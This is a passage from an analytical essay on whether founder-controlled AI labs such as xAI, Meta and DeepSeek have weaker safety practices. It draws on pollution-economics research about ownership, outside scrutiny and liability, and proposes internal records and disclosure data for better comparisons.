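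Excluding DeepSeek, which has no framework, raises the average for founder-controlled labs in this comparison. The comparison excludes Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral for the same reason. If all four counted as zero, the averages would be 12% for the founder-controlled labs and 15% for the rest.

A lab's safety promises are also a poor guide to what it does. xAI had committed to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which labs usually report them. xAI's written commitments matched Google DeepMind's on identifying and analysing risks, but scored 5% on plans to reduce them, the lowest of the twelve. Meta scored 20% on those plans, close to the median.

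The two measures also rank individual companies differently. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on its framework but well below it in the index. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework set out more explicit threat scenarios and firmer plans for monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's used vaguer language. The index counts research and other work that a framework may not mention.

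### What studies of pollution show

Pollution resembles AI risk in that the owner keeps the profit while other people bear much of the harm. There are thousands of polluting factories, and American law requires many of them to report their emissions, so researchers can compare owners far more reliably than they can with nine AI companies.

A controlling owner might pollute less because he expects to keep the company for decades. Cleaner equipment may take years to pay for itself, and lawsuits over old pollution may come long after a short-term investor has sold. *Public versus Private Firms* (2018) cites earlier research in which listed companies invested less than private ones, apparently because their shareholders wanted quick earnings. Neighbours also know whom to blame for pollution when a founder's or family's name is attached to the company.

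On the other hand, nobody can make a controlling owner listen to an objection. He also lacks one reason that large investment funds sometimes have for objecting. A fund that owns shares in hundreds of companies loses money if one of them harms the rest, while most of Musk's fortune is in companies he runs.

*Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) compared the greenhouse gas emissions of public and private American companies from 2007 to 2016, controlling for industry, location, year and many company characteristics. Independent private companies were less likely than public ones to pollute and to incur penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency. Private companies owned by private equity funds were no different from public ones. These funds usually plan to sell within a few years, so how long an owner expects to keep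 a company may matter more than whether it is listed.

Among the public companies, however, those with larger boards and more mutual fund shareholders had lower emissions. Shive and Forster suggest that closer oversight may reduce pollution. The funds may also have preferred cleaner companies.

The result for private companies offers little reassurance about founder-controlled labs. Meta and SpaceX are listed, so both would count as public in this study. Of the three labs, only DeepSeek resembled an independent private company when the index graded it, just before it took outside money, and only Mistral scored lower than DeepSeek.

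Private owners also seem to respond well to disclosure rules. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that when facilities came under new pressure to publish their emissions, those owned by public companies did worse than those owned by private ones. Disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 might therefore influence a founder who has no shareholders to please.

The best-known study of family control is *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures* (2010), by Pascual Berrone, Cristina Cruz and colleagues. It followed 194 listed American companies that had to report toxic emissions between 1998 and 2002. Family-controlled companies had better environmental records than the others, especially when their operations were concentrated in one area. Having a family member as chief executive made no difference. Companies without a controlling family had worse records when the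 chief executive owned more shares.

These results support the argument about reputation. Families apparently took more care because they had to live among the people they might poison, whereas owning shares did not make chief executives more careful. An AI lab has no equivalent neighbourhood. The people in the Grok images could live anywhere, and most would never meet Musk or his employees.

Later research is less favorable to family companies. *Corporate Social Responsibility versus Corporate Shareholder Responsibility* (2020), by Abeysekera and Fernando, found that family and non-family companies were equally willing to make environmental investments that also benefited shareholders, but family companies were less willing to make those that benefited only society. Many AI safety measures mainly benefit society.

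Stronger evidence comes from events that companies did not choose. Jing et al. (2022) found that companies emitted more toxic pollution after losing some of the financial analysts who followed them, for reasons such as the closure of a brokerage. This supports the view that a lack of outside scrutiny does harm, and it applies regardless of who owns the company.

Pat Akey and Ian Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) examined a 1998 Supreme Court decision that made it harder to charge some parent companies for cleaning up after their subsidiaries. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9% under the same owners, mainly because the companies spent less on controlling pollution. A founder may likewise be more careful if he can be held personally liable for the harm his lab causes.

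Chen and Wittry (2026) point out that regulators struggle to observe many harmful business decisions, such as how aggressively a drug company markets opioids, which leaves companies with a lot of discretion. AI labs have similar discretion over training and internal testing, which are harder to monitor than factory emissions. The pollution studies mostly measured harms that companies had to report, so they may understate how much depends on an owner's character when outsiders can't see what he is doing.

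### What would give a better test

Including more companies would help, but there may never be enough of them. The index scores vary so widely that researchers would need roughly two dozen labs of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a true gap of 0.7 points, and more than a hundred of each to detect the smaller gap that appears when Google DeepMind is counted in the other group.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a project that tests how models behave as autonomous agents. The results differed widely, and open-weight models did worst. A lab cannot raise its score on such a test by publishing a longer policy or answering a survey. Researchers would still have to compare labs that release their models in the same way. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the fair comparison is with Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral, which also do so.

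Tests of released models also miss what a lab does in private. To learn whether founders make different decisions, researchers would need records from inside each lab:

- how often bad test results delayed or cancelled a release, and who decided
- how long the lab took to fix a serious problem after learning of it
- how the lab used its most capable models before releasing them
- when votes or funding changed hands.

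With these records, researchers could follow the same lab before and after a change in control, and compare it with labs where control did not change. DeepSeek's first outside investment and Anthropic's initial public offering are possible cases. But both companies chose when to raise money, and may have changed their safety practices for the same reasons. A founder's sudden death would avoid this problem, but researchers might wait decades for a handful of cases.

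Officials will have some of this information sooner, from the incident reports that SB 53 requires. California's annual public summaries, due from 2027, will combine these reports and omit company names, so outsiders will not be able to sort the incidents by owner unless the state does so or gives researchers confidential access.
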